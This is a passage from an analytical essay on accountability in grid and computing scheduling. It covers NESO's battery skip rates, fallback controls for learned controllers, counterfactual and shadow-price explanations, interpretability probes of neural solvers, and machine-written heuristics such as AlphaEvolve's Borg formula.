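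In *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026), the outside analyst Modo Energy disputes the idea of steady progress. It also reports that NESO dispatched only 5 percent of in-merit battery offers in August 2026, down from 12 percent a year earlier. This measure appears to differ from NESO's, so the two sets of figures may not conflict.

The cost to consumers seems fairly small. NESO estimates that skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5 percent of what it spent on balancing supply and demand through this market. This is probably too high, because the estimate assumes perfect foresight and treats each five-minute period separately, ignoring that a battery used now may be empty later. The consultancy LCP Delta checked the analysis for January to September and agreed that it was likely an overestimate. The lost revenue still matters to the owners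 of skipped batteries, whatever the effect on household bills.

### When a skip is an override, and when it isn't

Skips can come from the software as well as from engineers overruling it, so the skip rate does not measure how often engineers overrule the software. The Open Balancing Platform is designed to minimize cost over a longer period, while the skip rate is based on each five-minute period in isolation. Suppose a plant's price is attractive from 6:00 to 6:30, but the plant changes output slowly. Its output may have to start rising before 6:00 and finish falling after 6:30, when the plant is not the cheapest option. The overall plan could be the best available and still produce skips at both ends.

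For reasons like this, NESO roughly estimates that the rate can't fall below about 21 percent. Other skips come from decisions that looked sensible at the time. NESO says the rate rose in June and July because engineers sometimes committed slower plants early to be safe and kept batteries in reserve. When conditions changed, some of the batteries turned out to be cheaper.

A root-cause project identified 38 possible explanations for the skips. In January 2026, NESO was still investigating whether the control room's dispatch advice was causing skips, and how many came from "individual operator decision making". If the advice is poor, NESO should fix the software, and engineers who ignore the advice may be right to do so. If the advice is good, the engineers may need more training or a better display.

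The clearest case of deliberate human judgment concerns batteries in congested areas. On a windy day, Scotland may produce more power than the lines to England can carry. If the owner of a Scottish battery plans to discharge it anyway, NESO pays the owner not to. Critchley (2026), in *UK*, explains that the owner makes money from this and still has the stored energy. The owner can then plan to discharge again in the next period, and NESO has to pay again, a practice called repetitive re-trading.

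An engineer who expects a battery to re-trade may pass over it and pay a generator to reduce its output, even though the battery's bid is cheaper at that moment. *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima et al., 2026) estimates that re-trading added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025. NESO's estimate for ordinary skips is about £35 million for the same year. The two figures cover different decisions, since the headline skip rate leaves out actions taken to manage congestion, but they suggest that always choosing the cheapest immediate option can cost more than skipping it.

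The engineers may be right, but Kirk Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the control room's decisions are inconsistent, which makes it hard for battery owners to know what to expect. NESO's review considered 16 options, and NESO consulted on its shortlist from October 29 to November 26, 2026. One of the leading short-term candidates is a rule that the control room should reduce generation before it turns to storage in congested areas. It would replace case-by-case overrides with a limit set in advance. Owners might dislike it, but they could argue against a published rule more easily than against an engineer's unrecorded reasoning.

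The main gap in the public record is the engineers' reasoning. NESO publishes daily files that list every unit in merit in each five-minute period and the reasons for leaving others out of the calculation. It does not publish the underlying congestion data, citing their sensitivity and the rules on market abuse. The owner of a skipped battery can therefore find out that it was skipped, but not why the engineer preferred another option. In January 2026, NESO was planning systems to log key decisions and the reasons for them.

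This seems to me the most useful lesson from the British case.

Putting a person in charge doesn't remove the need for an explanation, because a human decision can be as opaque to the people it affects as a solver's.

### A learned controller with an exit

NESO's engineers work mostly with classical tools. The best-known example of a learned controller that people can switch off is the cooling system in Google's data centers. It controls equipment rather than producing a schedule, but the same safeguards could apply to scheduling.

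In 2016, Google began using software that recommended settings, which operators reviewed and applied themselves. The operators found this took too much effort. In August 2018, Google and its sister company DeepMind described a version that made the changes itself. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the actions expected to use the least energy within the safety limits. The companies reported average energy savings of around 30 percent.

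The operators gave up approval of each action and got several other protections in return:

- The software estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
- It checked the chosen actions against safety limits that the operators had defined, and the data center's local control system checked them again.
- Google kept the software within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability.
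- If the software broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual transition to avoid sudden changes.
- Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary rule-based system would take over.

This arrangement combines limits set in advance with a fallback, and the local system's check does not depend on the neural networks being right. The conditions were also favorable, because the company that ran the software owned the building and paid the electricity bill, and the old rules could still cool the building without the AI. A grid operator may have a harder time keeping a fallback ready, especially if its staff stop using the old solver. The account comes from the companies, and the energy savings don't measure how well the fallback worked. To judge that, we would want to know how often operators used it and what happened when they did.

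The main objection to this view is that a person who cannot judge a proposal has only formal authority over it. Lisanne Bainbridge, Madeleine Clare Elish and Ben Green have each developed versions of this objection, and field experiments have tested whether overrides improve results. NESO's own assessment lends it some support. NESO expects the complexity facing its operators to "soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity", and plans to bring more AI tools into the control room to help them.

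## The case for requiring an explanation of each schedule

The third view is that a company should have to explain its schedules to the people they affect. Bovens's definition of accountability already requires an explanation. A dispatcher who doesn't know why the solver selected plant A can only answer that the solver selected it, which repeats the "computer as scapegoat" excuse.

Grid operators also have practical reasons for wanting explanations. In *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, Tirupati and Fu (2025) write that their employer, ERCOT, needs the applications that run its grid and market to be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable, for reasons that include legal disputes and regulatory compliance. They also cite a principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system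 reached its decision. An explanation that meets this standard is called faithful.

A realistic rule would require the company to keep the inputs, software version and result for each schedule, so that it can explain the schedule when someone asks. A control room like NESO's works too fast for staff to write a report on every decision.

With a classical solver, the obvious explanation is that the schedule was the cheapest. Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, warn that this can give a false sense of explainability. People chose the goal, the limits and the estimates, and other reasonable choices could have made a different schedule "optimal". The explanation also gives plant B's owner nothing to check or act on.

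### Shadow prices

A shadow price is how much the total cost would change if one limit were loosened by one unit. Shadow prices are useful for finding bottlenecks. A little more capacity on a transmission line saves nothing if the line's shadow price is zero, but extra capacity could save a lot if the price is high.

Demand has a shadow price too. In the two-plant example, plant A is producing 100 MW and has capacity to spare, so serving one more megawatt for the hour would cost 20 dollars. But this price can't explain why A is on. At 20 dollars per MWh, A would earn 2,000 dollars and cost 3,000 dollars to run, including 1,000 dollars to start up, so judging by the price alone, its owner should have left it off.

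This odd result occurs because the calculation holds the on/off decisions fixed and covers only small changes in output. The 20-dollar figure also applies only to the next 50 MW, which plant A could supply. The megawatt after that would require plant B to start and would add 822.10 dollars to the total.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) calls sensitivity analysis, which includes shadow prices, a kind of "factual explanation" because it shows how the solution responds when the inputs change. Goerigk and colleagues question whether this is a sufficient explanation, and the two-plant example suggests it isn't when the decision is whether to switch something on.

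### When the limits conflict

Sometimes there is no feasible schedule to explain. Suppose a fault holds plant A to 60 MW, plant B is closed for repairs, and demand is still 100 MW. A solver that reports only "infeasible" is not much help, especially if the problem has thousands of constraints. A better explanation is the smallest set of constraints that cannot all be met, which here are the demand, A's reduced capacity and B's closure.

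Software can find a set like this by elimination:

1. Start with all the limits, which conflict.
2. Remove one limit and check whether the rest still conflict.
3. If they do, leave it out. If they don't, put it back.
4. Repeat for every other limit.

Every remaining limit is necessary to the conflict. However, the set may not be the smallest possible, and removing the limits in a different order can produce a different set. If there are two separate conflicts, reporting only one could put all the blame on the planner who approved B's repairs.

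The same method can answer a "why not?" question about an ordinary schedule. If B's owner asks why B didn't run, an analyst can add two limits, one requiring B to run alone and another capping the total cost at 3,000 dollars. The conflict would include both limits and the 100 MW demand, which shows that B alone can't meet that demand within that cap.

A conflict set identifies the conflicting constraints but not the easiest way to resolve the conflict. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* points to research on the smallest change in the inputs that would make a problem feasible. With B closed, one answer is to restore 40 MW of A's capacity.

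### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Plant B lost by 10 dollars on 100 MWh, so it would have been chosen if its energy price had been below 22.00 dollars per MWh instead of 22.10. This explanation accounts for start-up costs, and B's owner can check it and act on it.

There are several other ways to change the same decision:

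| Input to change | Actual value | Value at which A and B tie | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's energy price | 22.10 dollars | 22.00 dollars | Down 0.5% |
| A's energy price | 20.00 dollars | 20.10 dollars | Up 0.5% |
| A's start-up cost | 1,000 dollars | 1,010 dollars | Up 1.0% |
| B's start-up cost | 800 dollars | 790 dollars | Down 1.3% |
| Demand | 100 MW | About 95.2 MW | Down 4.8% |

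So the "smallest" change depends on how we measure size and which inputs we allow to change. Someone has to make those choices, and the choices affect who seems responsible. The first row suggests B charged too much, while the last suggests B was unlucky with demand. A counterfactual can also reveal more than the company intended. An owner who knows the demand and the $22.00 threshold can work out that the winning schedule cost $3,000, which may be a competitor's private information.

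At 22.00 dollars, the two plants tie, and the solver could pick either. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak counterfactual, which makes the desired result true of at least one of the best schedules, from a strong counterfactual, which makes it true of all of them. B's owner would want the strong version, which means a price of 21.99 dollars if prices move in whole cents.

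Even that might not be enough in practice, because real solvers often stop before they find the cheapest schedule. With MISO's 1 percent tolerance, a solver could choose either plant if B's price were between 21.70 and about 22.30 dollars. The 22.00-dollar threshold is a property of the formulation, so we can't use it to determine what the solver would have done on a particular run.

A counterfactual is fairly easy to find when only one number can change. For demand, Engelhardt and colleagues' method would try values in order of their distance from the actual one, solving each case twice, once normally and once with the desired result imposed. It would stop at the first value where the two costs match. If demand changes in whole megawatts, that value is 95 MW, where B would cost $2,899.50 and A would cost $2,900.

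The search is much harder when many inputs can change at once, because every combination of changes creates a new scheduling problem. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that the general task is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when only one limit can change. Roughly speaking, it would probably stay hard even if a computer could solve each scheduling problem instantly. Their exact methods took up to a few hours on problems of choosing among up to 40 items to fit within a weight limit, whereas MISO's case had 1,085 generators.

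Goerigk and colleagues give up exactness for speed. Their algorithm tries random changes to the inputs and builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to separate the changes that produce the desired result from those that don't. It places the tests at boundaries where a schedule becomes feasible or infeasible, since the smallest change to a limit will usually lie on one. It then uses the tree to find a nearby change that works. In experiments on packing items and choosing sites for facilities, the algorithm was significantly faster than the available alternatives and gave good results. But it doesn't guarantee the smallest change, so it might report that B would have run at 21.50 dollars, which is true but overstates how much B's owner had to change the price.

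### Explaining a learned solver from the outside

The methods described so far explain the formulation, which is the same whether the solver is classical or learned. If a learned proxy outputs "A on, 100 MW", the company can still show that A was 10 dollars cheaper, and that may satisfy B's owner. This justifies the schedule but doesn't faithfully explain the model, which doesn't compare costs. It also won't help a planner predict when the model will be wrong, which requires tools that examine the model itself.

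**Feature attribution** estimates how strongly each input affected the output. One version, the saliency map, measures how much the output would change if each input moved slightly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applied this to a neural network that steered one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. At each step, the network scored turning left, going straight and turning right, and the aircraft took the highest-scoring action. The paper used a bar chart to show how fast that action's score would change with each input. The score was most sensitive to the no-fly zone's coordinates when the aircraft was near the zone, and the distance to the target mattered more later on.

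The chart shows what affected the highest score, not what made that action score higher than the other two, so it supports a narrower claim than it seems to. An input that raised all three scores equally would get a tall bar without affecting the choice. The no-fly zone also seems to have stayed in the same place throughout. If so, the network could not have learned what would happen if the zone moved.

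**An imitation tree** is a small decision tree trained to copy the learned solver. An analyst runs the solver on thousands of cases, fits a tree that reproduces as many of its choices as possible, and measures how often the two agree on new cases. If the plants' costs are fixed, the tree might contain only one test: if demand is 95 MW or less, run plant B; otherwise, run plant A.

Anyone can read the tree, but it is only as good as the sample. If every sample case had demand between 100 and 140 MW, a tree that always ran A might agree with the model perfectly without showing what the model does at 90 MW. A tree that agrees with the model 95 percent of the time could also be wrong about the schedule in dispute.

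**Counterfactuals through the model** come from changing the inputs and rerunning the learned solver until its decision changes, which at least tests the model's behavior directly. Suppose the model switches from plant A to plant B only when B's price falls below $21.50, but the threshold in the formulation is $22.00. At any price in between, the model would run A even though B was cheaper. B's owner would have a good complaint, and nobody would need to look inside the model to find the error.

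Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four ways to find such counterfactuals. They trained a policy to move bikes among five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing system, and then tried to explain its decisions in 100 situations. All four methods found a counterfactual 99 percent of the time, but they differed in speed and realism:

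- One method trains a neural network to turn a situation into a similar one in which the policy would act differently. It needed more than half a day of training, after which each explanation took less than a millisecond. However, only 82 percent of its explanations were physically plausible. The others broke basic rules, such as the rule that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for.
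- The other three methods search through sequences of actions in the simulator. They needed no training, and all of their explanations were plausible, but each one took between 35 and 191 seconds on average.

A dispatcher with five minutes to act probably couldn't wait three minutes for an explanation, though a planner reviewing yesterday's schedule could. The fast method can base its explanation on an impossible situation, which gives the dispatcher nothing to act on.

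### Looking inside routing solvers

A neural network turns its inputs into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the model can record these activations, which lets them make stronger claims about what the model computed. The main tools for analyzing activations are probes and sparse autoencoders.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts some fact from a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many cases, pair the activations with the fact, fit the formula, and test it on new cases. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

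*Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied probes to three learned solvers for the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every stop once. The solvers, AM, POMO and LEHD, all build the tour one stop at a time. In all three, the probes did better than chance at telling the correct next stop from one that was merely close by.

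Just before LEHD chooses a stop, it represents each candidate with 128 numbers. The researchers used their probes to pick the two that seemed most important. With only those two, LEHD produced 100-stop tours that were 0.65 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 0.57 percent with all 128. When the researchers set the two numbers to zero and kept the rest, the gap rose to 60 percent. This is strong evidence that the two numbers drive the choice, but we still don't know how the earlier layers calculate them.

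Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, found that the same three solvers work in quite different ways. AM and POMO follow a fairly rigid pattern. AM sweeps around the map counterclockwise and POMO clockwise, and both move back and forth between the outer and inner stops. They had been trained on evenly scattered stops, and when the stops were in clusters, they made unnecessary jumps between clusters. POMO improved after training on clustered stops. A fleet planner could use this kind of explanation to predict which days are likely to go badly.

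LEHD seems to look ahead. A probe could predict with about 80 percent accuracy which stop LEHD would choose two steps later. To test whether this information about later stops affects the immediate choice, the researchers worked out which stops would have followed LEHD's second-ranked next stop, then strengthened the signal for those later stops only. This shifted LEHD toward the second-ranked stop, while changes in random directions had no such effect.

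Another test replaced the activations for the tour's starting point with those of a stop that LEHD had already visited. If that stop lay in nearly the opposite direction, LEHD tended to visit the remaining stops in reverse order. The same change had little effect on POMO. These interventions are better evidence than a probe alone because they show that the solver's choices depend on the information.

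A sparse autoencoder is useful when researchers don't know what to look for. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to label. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the originals from that list. Researchers name each entry by looking at which cases make it large.

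*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2025) tried this on a solver whose 100-stop tours were about 99 percent optimal. The list was four times as long as the original set of activations, and about a tenth of its entries were active at once. Some entries responded to stops on the outer edge of the map, some to dense clusters, and some to stops along a dividing line. A person might use these concepts too, but the names are the researchers' own interpretations. They call their analysis "primarily correlational" because they didn't test whether changing an entry would change the tour.

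In *Beyond Solving*, the same team (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2026) later tried to make activations useful to planners by training probes to answer "what if" questions, such as which stop to drop to shorten a route the most. On real road networks with 100 stops, the probe's top five suggestions included the best stop 70 percent of the time. The figure was 66 percent for a simple rule that removes a stop and joins its neighbors, but the rule's first suggestion was right more often than the probe's. With 500 stops, probes that used only activations did worse than ones that used only the raw route data.

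These results are mixed, but they suggest that a planner could use a probe to make a shortlist and then solve those few cases properly, so that the final answer wouldn't depend on the probe being right.

### Finding the plan inside an agent

The most detailed accounts of planning inside a learned policy come from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle game. The player pushes boxes onto targets on a walled board, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. The agents in these studies act step by step, like the policies for grid control described earlier. If researchers could read such a policy's plan from its activations, a dispatcher might be able to see what it was about to do.

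Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of a box-pushing puzzle, which way the agent would later enter the square or push a box off it. Together, the predictions map the agent's route. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, the researchers then edited the agent's activations to favor the long one. Edits to the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random edits of a similar size.

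Not every accurate probe allows this sort of control. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most of its probes predicted well but had little effect when researchers tried to change the agent's behavior with them. Only the probe for box direction had a strong effect.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues went further and worked out part of the method. They found that certain groups of activations, called channels, store the agent's future moves. The network extends a path forward from each box and backward from each target, and cuts the path back when it meets an obstacle. When they erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. They also understood the method well enough to adjust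 an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards so that it could solve a 40-by-40 one.

Even so, the researchers couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. It is also unclear how much of this understanding would carry over to a power grid, because Sokoban has simple, fixed rules, while a grid policy would have to deal with uncertain demand and a large amount of equipment.

An explanation may also give a good reason that the model didn't act on. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three fairly small language models navigate a 5-by-5 grid with obstacles. In 34 to 58 percent of the positions tested, depending on the model, a probe identified the best move from the model's activations, but the model chose a worse one. A company that used such a probe to explain a schedule could describe a better decision than the one its software made.

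### Explanations in words

Few of the people affected by a schedule will want to read shadow prices or activations, so a company might use a language model to explain the schedule in ordinary sentences. Goerigk and colleagues mention several recent proposals to do this for optimization. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help operators, but the quality of a written explanation depends on the information the language model is given.

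An explainer that has only the inputs and the schedule may give a plausible reason without checking it. "Plant A ran because it was cheaper to start" is false, because A costs 200 dollars more to start. "Plant A ran because its energy was cheaper" is better but incomplete, because A's energy would still have been cheaper at 90 MW of demand, where B should run. A reader without the cost table couldn't easily spot either problem.

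Letting the language model run a classical solver is safer. If B's owner asks why B was off, the language model can set up a case in which B has to run alone, get the cost from the solver, and report the 10-dollar difference. It can then lower B's price until the solver's answer changes. The language model could still set up the wrong case, for example by changing A's price instead of B's. The company should save the altered inputs and results with its explanation so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

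This still doesn't make the explanation faithful if the original schedule came from a learned solver. A language model might write that "the software compared both plants and found A 10 dollars cheaper". The figure is correct, but the solver made no such comparison. A faithful explanation would be that the solver selected A and a separate calculation confirmed A was cheaper.

The difference matters most when the learned solver is wrong. Suppose it had chosen plant B at 22.10 dollars. A language model could explain that B ran because of its lower start-up cost. That would be accurate about the inputs, but it would make a 10-dollar mistake sound justified. Because of this danger, some critics argue that people should use only solvers they can read, instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

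## The case for using only solvers that people can read

The fourth view is that companies should not use an opaque solver for important decisions, even with an explanation attached. The best-known argument for it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, rather than scheduling. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build models they can understand in the first place.

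### Why an attached explanation must sometimes be wrong

Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that come from a second model built to imitate the first, like the imitation trees described earlier. If the second model matched the first completely, nobody would need the first. Otherwise, the second model must be wrong in some cases, and its readers usually can't tell which. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, so Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

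The argument doesn't apply to explanations that come from the formulation, such as the 10-dollar comparison between plants A and B, because these explanations aren't meant to describe the solver.

Rudin also points out that it is hard to combine an opaque model's output with information the model lacks. A dispatcher who hears about plant A's leaking valve needs to know whether the solver already allows for A's poor reliability. And when something goes wrong, a company with an opaque model and a separate explainer has two models to debug.

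Rudin's other main claim is that opaque models are often little or no more accurate than readable ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized facts. For example, Rudin worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, using cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

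### Does that claim carry over to scheduling?

Chance limits every prediction, so a simple model may predict which cable will fail as well as a complicated one does. This argument for readable models probably carries over only in part to scheduling, because a scheduling problem has a best answer that a solver can calculate and a short rule can miss.

In the two-plant example, the rule "run B if demand is 95 MW or less, otherwise run A" finds the cheapest schedule as long as the plants' costs stay the same. If B cut its price to 21.50 dollars per MWh, running B at 100 MW would cost 2,950 dollars, but the rule would still select A at 3,000 dollars, which is 1.7 percent more. We could add a test for B's price, but a rule that tested the prices of 1,085 generators would no longer be short.

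Rudin's point about finding mistakes seems more likely to carry over. A planner who can follow a solver's reasoning has a better chance of noticing wrong inputs.

Whether a solver counts as readable also depends on who has to read it. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, note that a standard classical method could count as interpretable because it follows known steps, but that this only helps people with the right training. If plant B's owner must be able to follow the whole calculation, requiring readable solvers would rule out classical solvers for large grids as well as learned ones.

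### Make the schedule follow a short rule

Goerigk and Hartisch's software takes a set of past scenarios and produces a few complete solutions, along with a small decision tree for choosing among them. It selects the solutions and the tree together to minimize average cost. For a grid, the result might be two or four standard schedules and a card listing when to use each.

Their experiments tested finding the shortest route across a network, not scheduling. A score of 100 percent meant taking the best route in every scenario, and zero meant always taking the single route that was best on average. On artificial 10-by-10 grids, they compared their tree with a method that could assign the same number of routes to scenarios without following a readable rule. On new scenarios, the tree scored about three percentage points lower when four routes were allowed and equally well with two. The comparison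 may favor the tree, because they gave the other method only as much time as the tree had needed.

The tree did much worse on real traffic. Goerigk and Hartisch used 4,363 measurements of speeds on Chicago's roads, half to build the trees and half to test them. With four routes, the tree scored 17.6 percent on the test data. When it could use only the day and time, which a driver could check without live traffic data, it scored 2.7 percent. So a readable tree seems to do only slightly worse than other methods that use only a few routes, but much worse than solving each case afresh.

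*Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) proposes rules that specify features of the solution instead of the whole solution, which can reduce this loss. A rule for a grid might set how many fast-starting plants to keep on and leave the choice of plants open.

Readable rules can improve a solver's performance. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) used data to imitate expert delivery drivers and measured the results with an Amazon score on which lower is better. A version with learned costs but no rules scored 0.0571. Adding rules that reflected the drivers' habit of finishing one zone before starting the next lowered the score to 0.0533. But the rules alone scored 0.0573, so the best version still depended on learned costs, which are harder to read.

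Evidence from outside scheduling suggests that most of the performance lost by using readable models is likely to come from a small share of cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) studied the allocation of donor kidneys. Its readable rules settled 93.5 percent of cases, and its decisions had an average cost 9.1 percent higher than an opaque model's. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2 percent of kidneys for which only one of its two readable models qualified to decide. A company could use readable rules for routine cases and send the difficult ones to a person or a stronger solver.

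### Replace a trained policy with a tree

Another approach is to train an opaque policy, copy it into a decision tree, and deploy the tree instead. Rudin's first objection then no longer applies, because the tree is the solver. Any difference from the original policy affects the quality of the schedule but doesn't make the explanation false.

Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, did this for the queue of jobs on a supercomputer. Their neural network scored each waiting job using its size, its estimated running time and how busy the machine was. The job with the highest score started first. A tree that copied these scores made slightly different choices, which led it into situations that weren't in its training data. The researchers dealt with this by repeating a few steps:

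1. Run the network on past jobs and record its scores.
2. Train a tree to reproduce the scores.
3. Let the tree schedule the same jobs, and have the network score the situations that come up.
4. Add these scores to the training data and train a new tree.

They also trained the tree only on moments when more than three jobs were waiting, since the choice matters less when the queue is short. This made the tree up to 48 percent smaller.

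In simulations based on records from two supercomputers, the tree's average waiting times were within 3 percent of the network's on one machine and 5 percent on the other. Compared with first come, first served, the tree reduced waits on the two machines by up to 70 and 36 percent.

These trees were 10 or 12 levels deep. Ten yes-or-no tests in a row can lead to as many as 1,024 outcomes, so a manager could trace one decision but would struggle to grasp the whole tree. The top levels were still informative. When Li and colleagues trained a network with a reward based on how long jobs had already waited, the tree showed that the network had learned something close to first come, first served. A better reward cut waiting times and delays by up to 66 percent. Li and colleagues set up this comparison as a demonstration, but a company could find a real mistake in the goal it gives a network the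 same way.

*Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) reports that training readable models on a policy's decisions makes those models efficient to select and tune.

### Have a language model write the code

In the third approach, a language model writes and improves a heuristic, a rule for finding a good answer without proving it is the best. This approach falls between a classical solver and a learned one because a trained model writes the method, but only ordinary code runs to produce the schedule.

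The leading example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the most promising versions become the basis for further changes. Google applied AlphaEvolve to Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job, so any spare processors it has are stranded.

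AlphaEvolve's heuristic is one short formula. For each machine that could run a job, let *c* be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The score is:

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

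| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| Y | 10 | 10 GB | 0.2 | 0.8 | −5.25 |
| Z | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

Machine Y scores worst because the job would leave it with 8 processors but only 2 GB of memory. The last two terms of the formula add up to 2 when the shares are equal, and their sum grows without limit as the shares diverge, while the first two terms add up to at most 2. So the heuristic mostly selects for a balanced fit, and between two balanced machines it selects the emptier one.

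Google developed the heuristic with a simulator of its data centers, tested it on more recent workloads, and then deployed it everywhere. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google preferred it to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Readability doesn't seem to have reduced performance here, although Google's account doesn't include the other policy's results.

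The heuristic also ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job on a machine that is too small. This is a sensible precaution, because *Vulcan* (2025) reports that language models often introduce bugs when they write complex system heuristics from end to end. A grid operator could similarly let machine-written code suggest which plants to consider first and use a classical solver to enforce the limits.

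Later uses have been more varied. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved heuristics in Google's Spanner database and found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve routing efficiency by 10.4 percent, saving more than 15,000 kilometers a year. But in work on power grids, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network, which people cannot read, raising the share of cases in which the network found a feasible solution from 14 percent to over 88 percent.

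Researchers outside Google have had similar success. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had a language model write heuristics for assigning virtual machines to physical ones, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Across five attempts, the heuristics needed an average of 8.5 percent fewer machines than a standard rule that packs machines tightly.

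### Code that people can read but not understand

The main objection to this approach is that people may be able to read every line of a program without knowing why it works. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined heuristics from FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible as the items arrive. This is a simpler version of Borg's problem.

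One heuristic was a list of 11 if-then statements, several of which had no effect. Herrmann and Pallez worked out that the heuristic put an item in a bin if that would nearly fill the bin, and otherwise chose a bin that would have plenty of room left. This makes sense because no item was smaller than 20 units, so a bin with 15 units left could not hold another item.

Another heuristic was only a few lines long but much harder to understand. It subtracted the previous bin's score from each bin's score, for no obvious reason. Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to work out roughly what it did, and found that it depended on a threshold of about 20 units that appears nowhere in the code. They concluded that a black box would have required the same work.

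Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers. Versions of this rule beat FunSearch's first heuristic by 0.71 percent and its second by 0.12 percent on the problems for which FunSearch had developed them. Making the rule understandable did not reduce performance, but it took expert work. They acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find one, which suggests that machine-written code can be useful even if a company never deploys it.

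The harder heuristic was also less reliable on new problems. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five machine-written heuristics and five hand-written ones on 6,064 packing problems. A simple hand-written rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it, came first overall, and FunSearch's list of if-then statements came second. The heuristic that puzzled Herrmann and Pallez used the most extra bins on all 12 datasets.

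Newer language models write better heuristics than the much older one FunSearch used, but their code isn't necessarily easier to understand. *VRPAgent* (2025) couldn't fully explain how its machine-written routing code performed so well, even after three experts reviewed it. Code can also be hard to follow because of its size. *EvoSpeak* (2025) describes how scheduling rules produced by an older evolutionary method often grow into large, deeply nested trees.

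One reply is to set a stricter standard than readability. Herrmann and Pallez call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. A company could test this by giving dispatchers the rule and some new cases and asking them to predict what the solver will do. AlphaEvolve's formula would probably pass this test when the choice is between three machines. It is harder to say from the formula alone why preferring emptier machines suits Google's workloads.

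Another reply is that readable code at least helps people find out why a solver fails. Karimi and colleagues also had a language model write heuristics for deciding which requests to admit to a batch with limited capacity. When optimized for average performance, the heuristics admitted 29.8 percent more value than first come, first served, but did worse on 7.5 percent of the request streams. The failures were mostly on short streams, and the reason was visible in the code. The heuristics turned away low-value requests to leave room for better ones, which sometimes never came.

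The researchers then had the language model optimize the average of the worst 5 percent of comparisons with the first come, first served rule. The new heuristics limited how many requests they turned away. Their average gain fell to 12.3 percent, but they did worse than that rule on fewer than 0.01 percent of streams.

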